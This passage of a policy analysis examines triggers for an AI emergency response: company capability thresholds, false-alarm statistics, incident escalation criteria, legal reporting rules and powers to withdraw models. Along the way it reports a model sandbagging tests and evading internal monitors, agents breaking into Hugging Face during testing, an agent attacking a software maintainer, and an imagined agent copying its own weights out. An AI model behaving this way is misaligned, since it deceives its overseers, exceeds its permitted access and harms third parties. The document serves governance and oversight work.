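| New biological or chemical weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work itself with laboratory tools; same halt | Replaces scarce specialists in a well-resourced team; extend existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers | A model over both lines stops development at OpenAI but not necessarily at Anthropic |
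| Automated AI research | Speeds up progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months, or is a superhuman research agent; same halt | Doubles the rate of progress, or replaces all research staff at competitive cost; more security, monitoring and external review | A model that doubles the pace may cross only Anthropic's line |

The baselines also differ. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its model with the best AI models of 2023. The same model adds less when measured against a later baseline, so it looks less dangerous.

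Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a binding threshold for self-replication, although it is among the most popular red lines. OpenAI researches the ability but has not set a formal threshold, because it considers its account of the danger too immature. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold to a checkpoint that prompted further testing, having concluded that the abilities it had originally specified did not call for stronger safeguards. Its current table does not include self-replication. A model that could copy itself without approval would break the first rule on the Beijing scientists' list, but that ability alone would not oblige either company to stop.

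Even a single company may use two sets of thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its Preparedness Framework tracks three categories, which do not include harmful manipulation or loss of control.

To harmonise their thresholds, companies would have to agree on common wording, a baseline, the tools and number of attempts a model gets in the test, how much evidence is enough, and the minimum action to take when a threshold is crossed. They would also need a steady supply of new, secret tests, since a test on which one model scores 100% cannot measure any improvement in the next model. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. For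 now, OpenAI and Anthropic make some of their commitments depend on what rivals do.

Mengesha proposes starting with a registry run by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mismatches like those in the table would then show up before an emergency, though the parties would still have to resolve them.

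In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It now looks for a strong overall argument that a model is safe. This is sensible for one company with time to think, but in a synchronised response several parties would have to reach the same conclusion quickly, and they could disagree for weeks over whether a safety argument was strong enough.

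### Researchers' views on a line for automated AI research

Automated AI research is an especially hard case because it has no single forbidden act to test for. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

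Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But participants disagreed about whether to set red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as making companies report how far they have automated their research, and five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds.

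The main objection, as a forecasting researcher at a non-profit put it, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivates it. Inspectors can easily check a benchmark score, but a model might reach it without setting off any runaway improvement. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but people would disagree about whether it had begun.

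Anthropic's experience supports the objection. The company revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a steady rate of progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already written that confidently ruling out that an earlier version had been crossed was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

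A former frontier-company researcher gave the best reply, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will misjudge some cases, but outsiders can see whether a company has broken it, and executives under commercial pressure will find it harder to reinterpret. Supporters of red lines can add that a line need not mark the point where models become dangerous, as long as models reliably reach the line first. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement works this way. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on security and safety research by then, well before a model can fully automate AI research.

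One participant at a frontier company thought that any threshold fixed now would look "pretty silly" later, and that stopping at it could sacrifice useful progress for nothing. Reporting requirements avoid this problem, but somebody still has to decide which reported results call for action. The supporters' case for early lines is therefore stronger when crossing them triggers further tests or tighter security than when it immediately stops research.

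The study is more useful for its arguments than for its numbers. The researchers found some participants through personal contacts, and only about one in seven of those invited took part. The first author developed the answer categories alone and used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place a year before OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold.

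### False alarms and missed dangers

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose companies assess 100 models a year and two are over the line. The test detects 90% of the models over the line and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, this gives 1.8 true alarms (2 × 0.9) and 4.9 false ones (98 × 0.05). Almost three-quarters of the alarms are false, although the test is right about 95% of the time.

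The companies could require a second test to agree before they act. If it is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the expected number of false alarms falls to 98 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.25 a year. True alarms fall only to about 1.6, so most alarms are now real. However, the expected number of dangerous models missed rises from 0.2 to 0.38 a year, or from one every five years to about one every two and a half.

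They could also act when either test raises an alarm, which gives fewer misses but many more false alarms. The table compares these rules. Its last two rows assume that when one test gets a model wrong, there is a 50% chance that the other does too.

| Rule for acting | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.80 | 4.90 | 0.20 |
| Both tests agree, independent errors | 1.62 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
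| Either test, independent errors | 1.98 | 9.56 | 0.02 |
| Both tests agree, half of errors shared | 1.70 | 2.45 | 0.30 |
| Either test, half of errors shared | 1.90 | 7.35 | 0.10 |

Shared errors remove much of the benefit of a second test. If both tests must show that the threshold has been crossed to trigger a response, false alarms are ten times as common as they would be with independent errors, and if either test is enough, misses are five times as common.

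In practice, the errors are likely to overlap because both tests examine the same model, often with similar methods. A model that detects it is being tested and deliberately does badly can score too low on both. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to, although in the company's other evaluations Astra respected safety limits more often than its predecessor. If the answers were in the model's training data, both tests may overstate its ability. Testers may also overlook the same things. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. A second laboratory using the same methods would probably have made the same mistake.

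A second test is most useful when it can fail for different reasons than the first, such as when experts attack a real system after an automated benchmark. Organisations that want an independent check should change the method as well as the people who run it.

These numbers are a reason not to shut a model down automatically because of a single capability test. In a synchronised response, each false alarm could stop several companies' services at once. Mengesha warns that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed. A better design would match the response to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm could automatically trigger a release delay, tighter security and a different kind of test, all fairly easy to undo. A shutdown would require a second alarm or evidence that the model was already causing harm.

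Acting at once on the single test would be easier to justify if more models became dangerous. If 20 of the 100 were over the line, the test would give 18 true alarms and only four false ones.

### Models used only inside a company

A trigger tied to public release would miss a model that a company keeps for its own use. Field and colleagues found that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 out of 25, for the expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such models for themselves. Participants' most common reason for expecting companies to keep them internal was that a company would not want to give its rivals a tool for catching up. Others pointed out that companies need revenue and cannot easily hold back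 their best products.

OpenAI's framework covers major agents that it uses only internally, and its Critical threshold applies during development whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI therefore had to respond to Astra in August, when the public could not yet use it.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. Thirty days may be reasonable for a public report, but it is far too long for an emergency alert. The requirement also does not cover an internal model whose only unusual danger is its skill at hacking.

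The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, showed that capability tests can themselves be dangerous. To learn whether a model can break into well-protected systems, testers have to let it try. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it had not monitored all training and test runs in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

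OpenAI has since added a trigger based on what a model does during development. It now monitors every test and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) in which its more capable models use tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

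The 30-minute rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. It can work because one company controls the computers and the pause affects a single activity rather than every customer. The rule also depends on the problem being detected, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

Several companies could agree on a similar trigger for internal models, but they would have to tie it to a point before release, such as a checkpoint during training or the first time a model uses tools. Outsiders cannot test an internal model, so they would depend on the developer to tell them that the model had crossed the line.

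## Incidents as triggers

An incident, such as a cyberattack by a model or a theft of weights, can also trigger a response. Nobody then has to argue about whether a test score predicts real danger. But the response starts later, perhaps after irreversible harm, and officials need a rule for identifying the few incidents that require help from other countries.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Five of the six researchers belong to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and the sixth to The Future Society, which helped to organise the Global Call. The team reviewed the EU AI Act, California's AI law SB 53 and emergency rules from fields such as health, finance and aviation. They kept eight of 27 possible criteria. They dropped intent, for example, because responders rarely know it at first, and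 because countries must report a dangerous disease outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

### Eight questions and three outcomes

Assessors take the questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the case. "Escalate" starts an international response. "Alert" means sharing information or offering help to a country that lacks the capacity to cope. "Discard" means no international action, although the developer or a national government may still act.

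1. Cause: did AI help to cause the incident? Assessors discard the case if they are fairly confident that it did not. If they are unsure, they keep the case provisionally and look for more evidence.
2. Scope: does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? The written framework excludes none.
3. Immediate triggers: has AI given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model leaked, without confirmation that anyone has contained them? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? A single yes means escalate.
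4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, assessors treat them as one incident and combine the harm.
5. Severity: has any one category of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to privacy, reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Spread: has the incident harmed people in at least two countries? If so, escalate. If harm is still spreading across borders, assessors escalate when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise they issue an alert.
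7. Permanence: will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Near miss: did somebody narrowly avert severe harm from a failure that could also affect other developers or countries? If so, issue an alert. If not, discard the case.

A case that falls short on severity can still escalate because of its spread or permanence. The spread question is much easier to satisfy because it sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would trigger an international response to a fault that cost one customer in France and another in Spain a few euros each. Requiring harm of at least level 3 ("substantial") would fix this.

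### The stress test

Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten documented incidents. They chose cases from four areas of severe risk (manipulation and psychological harm, loss of control, CBRN weapons, and cyberattacks), along with less familiar problems such as poisoned training data. They also wanted difficult cases that the framework might fail to handle. For most incidents, they then changed details, such as the number of countries affected or how much the developer's data showed, to see when the outcome would change.

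| Incident | Outcome | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Spread |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database of user details and access tokens exposed | Alert | Near miss |
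| Chatbots from several companies appeared to contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | Spread |
| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Cause |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | Cause |
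| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | Severity |
| A network linked to the same agency planted false stories for AI developers to train on | Escalate | Severity |

Five incidents led to escalations, two led to alerts, and the researchers discarded three. The last case in the table is part of the one above it, so the five escalations cover four separate events.

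The Moltbook case shows how the variations worked. Security researchers got into the platform's database in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The platform fixed the flaw within hours, so there was little harm and the case led only to an alert. If criminals had used the tokens to move money, the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the case would have escalated.

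### How the deepfakes added up

In January 2026, thousands of people acting separately used Grok to make sexualised images of real people and post them on the social network X. At the peak, they made about 6,700 an hour. A single image would not justify an international response, so the outcome depended on how the assessors added the images up.

The first three questions were straightforward. Grok had clearly generated the images, no exclusion applied, and nothing had set off an immediate trigger. The fourth question was about a shared root cause, and the framework recognises three kinds:

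- Technical: the incidents involve the same model, dataset or component, and another occurred within about 30 days.
- Contextual: people use different systems in the same way, or the same group suffers, within about 60 days.
- Capability: different models behave in the same harmful way within about 90 days. This period is the longest because reports from several companies take time to accumulate.

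The assessors found both a capability and a contextual cause, so they combined the images into one incident. They identified toxic content and harm to privacy and rights, but rated the combined harm at only level 3. The upper levels of the scale describe tangible outcomes, which fit injuries and financial losses better than humiliation, and level 3 harm in several categories does not add up to level 4. The presence of children among the victims did not affect the score, although the research group AI Forensics found that nearly a tenth of the content it recovered depicted minors in sexual activities.

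The case escalated at the next question because regulators in at least twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. Grouping the images still mattered because it let the assessors treat the complaints from those jurisdictions as one event.

The paper is inconsistent about the score, though. The detailed walkthrough gives level 3, while the discussion puts the total at level 4 or 5, which would have escalated the case one question earlier. Either figure is defensible without a formula for adding up thousands of lesser harms. EU rules for financial firms are more precise. Firms must combine related computer failures over a rolling six-month window and compare the total with fixed limits, such as 100,000 affected clients. A trigger for deepfakes could similarly use a number of confirmed victims.

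The Russian influence campaign revealed a problem with the time windows. Investigators linked some of its incidents only months or years later, after the windows had closed, and the framework has no way to reopen them. Three of the four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors found the links. The assessors knew of the links when they scored the case, but an official who saw the incidents one at a time might well have dismissed each one.

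### The ricin plot and other disputed verdicts

After arrests in Gujarat in November 2025 over an alleged ricin plot, Indian authorities reported finding precursor chemicals and evidence that the suspects had scouted targets. The assessors discarded the case on the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology. If AI had demonstrably helped to produce the ricin, the case would have escalated immediately under the CBRN trigger.

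The suspect's chatbot history, if there is one, could settle the matter. Police and the AI company would hold it, and an international assessor might never see it. The framework's rule is to keep a case while the evidence is incomplete, so the plot should arguably have stayed open. Gomez and colleagues raise the option of a "hold for investigation" status for suspected CBRN cases.

Two other verdicts fit the written rules poorly. The assessors discarded the Israeli case because of a military exclusion, although the framework says it excludes no field. They estimated the harm at level 5, so without the exclusion the case would have escalated. In the case of the agent that attacked a software maintainer, nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model, but the assessors assumed that the developer could still intervene. If they had treated this as unconfirmed, the third immediate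 trigger would have applied.

A stricter reading could therefore give seven escalations, one alert, one discarded case and one case on hold. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently, and they want governments, developers and members of the public to repeat the exercise.

Ten cases are enough to expose gaps, since even one badly scored incident can show that a severity scale handles psychological harm poorly. But they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because there is no independent list of correct answers and the same researchers wrote the questions, chose the incidents and judged the results. Most of the cases were already notorious, so estimating how often the framework would raise a false alarm would also require running it on a large sample of ordinary incidents.

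### What the law counts as an incident

Legislators have drawn the line in different places. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- somebody's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
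- serious harm to property or the environment.

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats this list. A single death is enough, and the list sets no minimum level of harm for a breach of fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticized. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify its implementation, so drafters of a new trigger should work from the amended text.

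SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
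3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The 50-person and $1 billion thresholds apply to only some kinds of incident. They come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts as an incident if it results in even one injury, and deception counts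 even if nobody is injured.

A separate definition in the law's whistleblower chapter also covers thefts of weights that cause only property damage, but the duty to report does not. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless somebody was hurt.

Legislators chose the harm requirement deliberately. An early analysis by the California Assembly describes a bill aimed at risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later lowered the number of people in that threshold but narrowed some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to another Assembly analysis.

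The table applies both legal definitions and the proposed framework to some invented events.

| Event | EU AI Act, 2024 definition | SB 53 duty to report | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a dangerous model's weights, but nobody is hurt yet | Probably not covered | Not covered | Escalate unless containment is confirmed |
| An agent escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone | Covered only if another listed harm follows | Covered only if it involves qualifying deception or a catastrophic risk materialises | Escalate |
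| A chatbot's advice contributes to one death | Covered | Not covered | Depends on severity and spread |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors | Not covered without a listed harm | Covered if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Escalate if the developer cannot confirm control |
| Thousands of small harms share a cause | Covered only if one qualifies by itself | No provision for adding them up | Assess them together |

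The escaped agent in three countries would therefore trigger an international response under the proposed framework but might fall outside both laws. The same is true of an agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, if the damage is limited and the developer cannot confirm that it has control of the agent.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models accept broader duties. They must search media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The code also covers serious security breaches, including theft of model weights.

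### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues trace most of the gaps to four features of existing rules, and suggest a remedy for each.

| Feature of the rules | What they can miss | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They require confirmed harm | Stolen weights, help with CBRN weapons | Immediate triggers for a few kinds of event |
| They assess each incident separately | Mass deepfakes, manipulation campaigns | Group incidents that share a root cause within a set period |
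| They use legal terms that nobody can measure quickly | Breaches of fundamental rights | Agree on measurable substitutes in advance and try them on real cases |
| They expect an event with a beginning and an end | Continuing psychological harm | Set tolerance limits and act when harm exceeds them |

The third remedy matters because an engineer cannot identify an infringement of EU law from a server log. Somebody first has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach that the developer can observe. For privacy, the sign might be a set number of confirmed non-consensual images in a day. Regulators could still find a breach below that number, but the developer would know when to raise the alarm.

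All of the remedies require data. A developer can see that its model gave dangerous advice but usually not what the user did next, while a hospital can see the injury but not the conversation. Developers also have the least incentive to report what they see, and the researchers consider this a reason to make reporting mandatory.

### Triggers that need no proof of harm

The immediate triggers are modeled on the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries notify the World Health Organization of outbreaks. National officials must always report four diseases, without having to show that the outbreak is severe: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other outbreaks, they assess whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it risks spreading internationally, and whether it risks leading to restrictions on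 travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must notify the WHO, even if they have not confirmed the cause.

Gomez and colleagues would reserve the AI equivalent for events in which there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. A theft of model weights fits these conditions well, because the developer may discover it within hours but might never learn that a buyer abroad had used the model to design a weapon.

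The comparison with smallpox has limits, because a laboratory can identify the virus, but deciding whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon requires judgement. The trigger for stolen weights also applies only if the model would significantly help people who misuse it, so it is open to the same disputes as capability thresholds. Companies could settle these in advance by listing which of their models qualify. The theft of any listed model would then activate the trigger, and nobody would have to evaluate the model during an emergency.

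Read literally, the loss-of-control trigger would escalate every incident involving an open-weight model, because developers can never confirm that they could shut down every copy. The trigger would work better if it applied only when neither the developer nor the operator could stop the system.

The health rules are also a better precedent for raising an alarm than for ordering a shutdown. They require a government to report a case of smallpox, but a case does not automatically close borders.

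### Tolerance limits for continuing harms

Some harms have no clear start. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an Anthropic study that checked 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and mild cases between one in 70 and one in 50. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

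Such harm occurs in many countries every week, so it would always meet the framework's criterion for spread. Permanent escalation would soon become meaningless, but officials who dismissed the problem as normal might not notice it getting worse.

Finance offers one way to set incident triggers. Banks expect some fraud every day, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, the researchers propose that companies agree on common categories of harm, then monitor them continuously before setting limits. At present, OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things in different ways and publish occasional snapshots.

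Suppose regulators took OpenAI's rate of seven users in 10,000 as the baseline and required a response if the rate stayed more than a quarter above it for four weeks. A lasting rise to nine in 10,000 would cross the limit. If the number of users stayed the same, about 140,000 more people would show these signs each week.

If ChatGPT's user base doubled and the rate stayed the same, the number of people at risk would rise to about a million without triggering a limit based only on the rate. Regulators would therefore need a second limit on the total. They would also have to keep the same baseline for some years, because a slow increase would never count as abnormal against a baseline recalculated every month. A better detector could raise the measured rate without any change in users' health, so companies would have to run the old and new detectors side by side before changing the limit.

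Choosing a baseline also means judging how much harm is acceptable. If regulators adopt today's rate, they accept the harm that half a million people may already be suffering. They could instead set a target below that rate and tighten the limit over time.

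## Who is told and who decides

OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to show that a suspected breach by a model in testing is a false alarm. Developers have longer to tell a government, from one hour to 15 days depending on the country and the kind of harm. The rules do little to ensure that the warning reaches other countries.

An engineer at the developer is usually the first to notice an incident, but managers may prefer to wait. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff working on critical safety risks who warn the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. These protections matter because most of the duties below start only when the company itself recognises an incident.

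### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | What the developer or operator reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, California | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, New York | A safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
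| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice, same models | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Same |
| EU code of practice, same models | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
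| EU code of practice, same models | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice, same models | Other serious harm | 15 days | Same |
| EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Authorities in the country where it happened |
| China's national measures on cybersecurity incidents | A relatively serious incident or worse | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office |

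The EU code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Under the code, making a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay it.

California's reporting period starts when the incident is discovered, whereas the EU code's starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that needs three weeks to trace an attack to its own model could therefore report almost a month after the attack and still meet the EU deadline.

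China's deadlines are the shortest, but they come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. The rules cover damage to networks, information systems and data, so they would probably apply to an agent that broke into a company's servers but probably not to a chatbot that helped somebody plan a poisoning. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidance specifically on emergencies in generative AI services, which covers a wider range of incidents but which companies can depart from. Zhang and colleagues report that it sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

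The invented case of the escaped agent shows how poorly these deadlines are coordinated. Suppose the developer is in California and has signed the EU code, the cloud provider is in Germany, and the university is in China. At 9 a.m. on Monday, they all discover that the agent has copied its own weights to outside machines. If the damage is serious enough, the university has until 1 p.m. to tell its provincial cyberspace office. The developer has until Saturday morning to tell the AI Office in Brussels. It may not have to report in California at all, because nobody has been hurt, so the officials with the most influence over it could be the last to hear.

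California might not pass the warning on, either. SB 53 lets the emergency office and the Attorney General send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Foreign governments are not on that list, so a warning to Germany or China would have to go through the US federal government.

### Who can order a model withdrawn

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over general-purpose models. It may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where the Commission considers this "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Its AI Office can also demand documents and test models, and a panel of independent scientists can send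 it a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU.

Lawmakers designed this procedure for supervision, though, and it sets no timetable for an emergency. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests anything, and the developer can challenge a fine in court. The order would also apply only to the EU market, so a developer could withdraw its model from Europe and keep it running everywhere else. That would do little to stop a model that is attacking European targets from servers in Virginia.

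Under interim measures from 2023, Chinese regulators require providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. The measures apply to services for the public, so they largely don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

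China can draw on a much older system for emergencies. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and more senior levels of government take over as an event becomes more severe or spreads. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents among the dangers to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major public security emergency. That could contain an escaped AI agent when nobody knows which machines it is on, but it would also cut off everyone else there.

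China is therefore well equipped to respond after something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues see prevention as weaker, because existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain frontier safety policies. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already includes "yellow lines" that call for more oversight and "red lines" that can trigger limits on development or release.

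The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but the government can restrict foreigners' access to a model at short notice, as its order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. SB 53 does not let the state order a model offline.

Three proposals in Congress would change the federal position. As of 4 December 2026 none was law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how early the government would step in:

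- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

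The provision for evaluators may be the most useful part of the three texts in an emergency, because an official who already works inside the company could see the engineer's warning the same day, without waiting for a formal report.

| Who decides | What they can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | In force |
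| Chinese regulators | Suspend a public AI service that breaks the rules; block foreign ones | In force |
| China's State Council | Approve local limits on network communications in a major emergency | In force |
| US federal government | Restrict foreign access to particular models | Used in June 2026; no general AI law |
| California's Attorney General | Seek penalties | In force |
| A new regulator in the US Commerce Department | Block dangerous models | Three proposals |

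None of the powers in force obliges one government to act because another has done so.

### How well prepared governments are

Officials with the power to act still need to know when an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies had not settled on a consistent approach to escalation in their safety frameworks. Governments and developers also disagreed about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs would be best.

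The RAND researchers attribute part of the problem to detection, which relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with little checking by independent evaluators. Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment, but they may not be enough against a capable model, and may fail if it has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation protocols and train with them regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to track computing resources. Tracking would help in the invented case, where the first sign of trouble is a customer account that keeps renting servers.

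The study came out in July 2025, before most of the laws above took effect. Those laws now set reporting deadlines and specify who receives the reports, but they still don't set the missing threshold for when the recipient should treat an incident as an emergency.

A more recent survey suggests that governments are better at monitoring AI risks than at responding to them. The World Internet Conference's assessors judged that about two-thirds of the 24 countries they reviewed had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks. Only around 40% had them for emergency response, recovery and learning from incidents, under 30% for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises, and about a fifth for limiting what deployed systems may do. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income countries, which scored better overall, so a globally representative sample would probably score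 lower.

The lack of exercises is the easiest of these gaps to close. The assessors point to public health, where the World Health Organization (WHO) ran a multinational simulation called Polaris II in April 2026 to test information flows, the movement of staff and coordination between countries. An AI version could start by checking telephone numbers, so that countries learn during a drill, rather than in an emergency, if the duty officer in one capital cannot reach the right person in another on a Sunday.

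AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could supply the technical judgement that ministers lack. Chatham House wants governments to give them formal roles in a crisis, since their research links and their agreements with leading developers give them access that other public bodies do not have. In the invented case, an institute that had already tested the agent might be able to confirm whose model it was without the developer having to show its weights to the cloud provider.

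The institutes now mainly test and advise. To give them a larger role, ministers would have to settle rivalries with other agencies, such as those for cybersecurity, and guarantee the institutes' funding and political standing. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for routine access may also be slow to declare that one of them has lost control of a model. A statutory right of access would make it easier for the institute to say so plainly.

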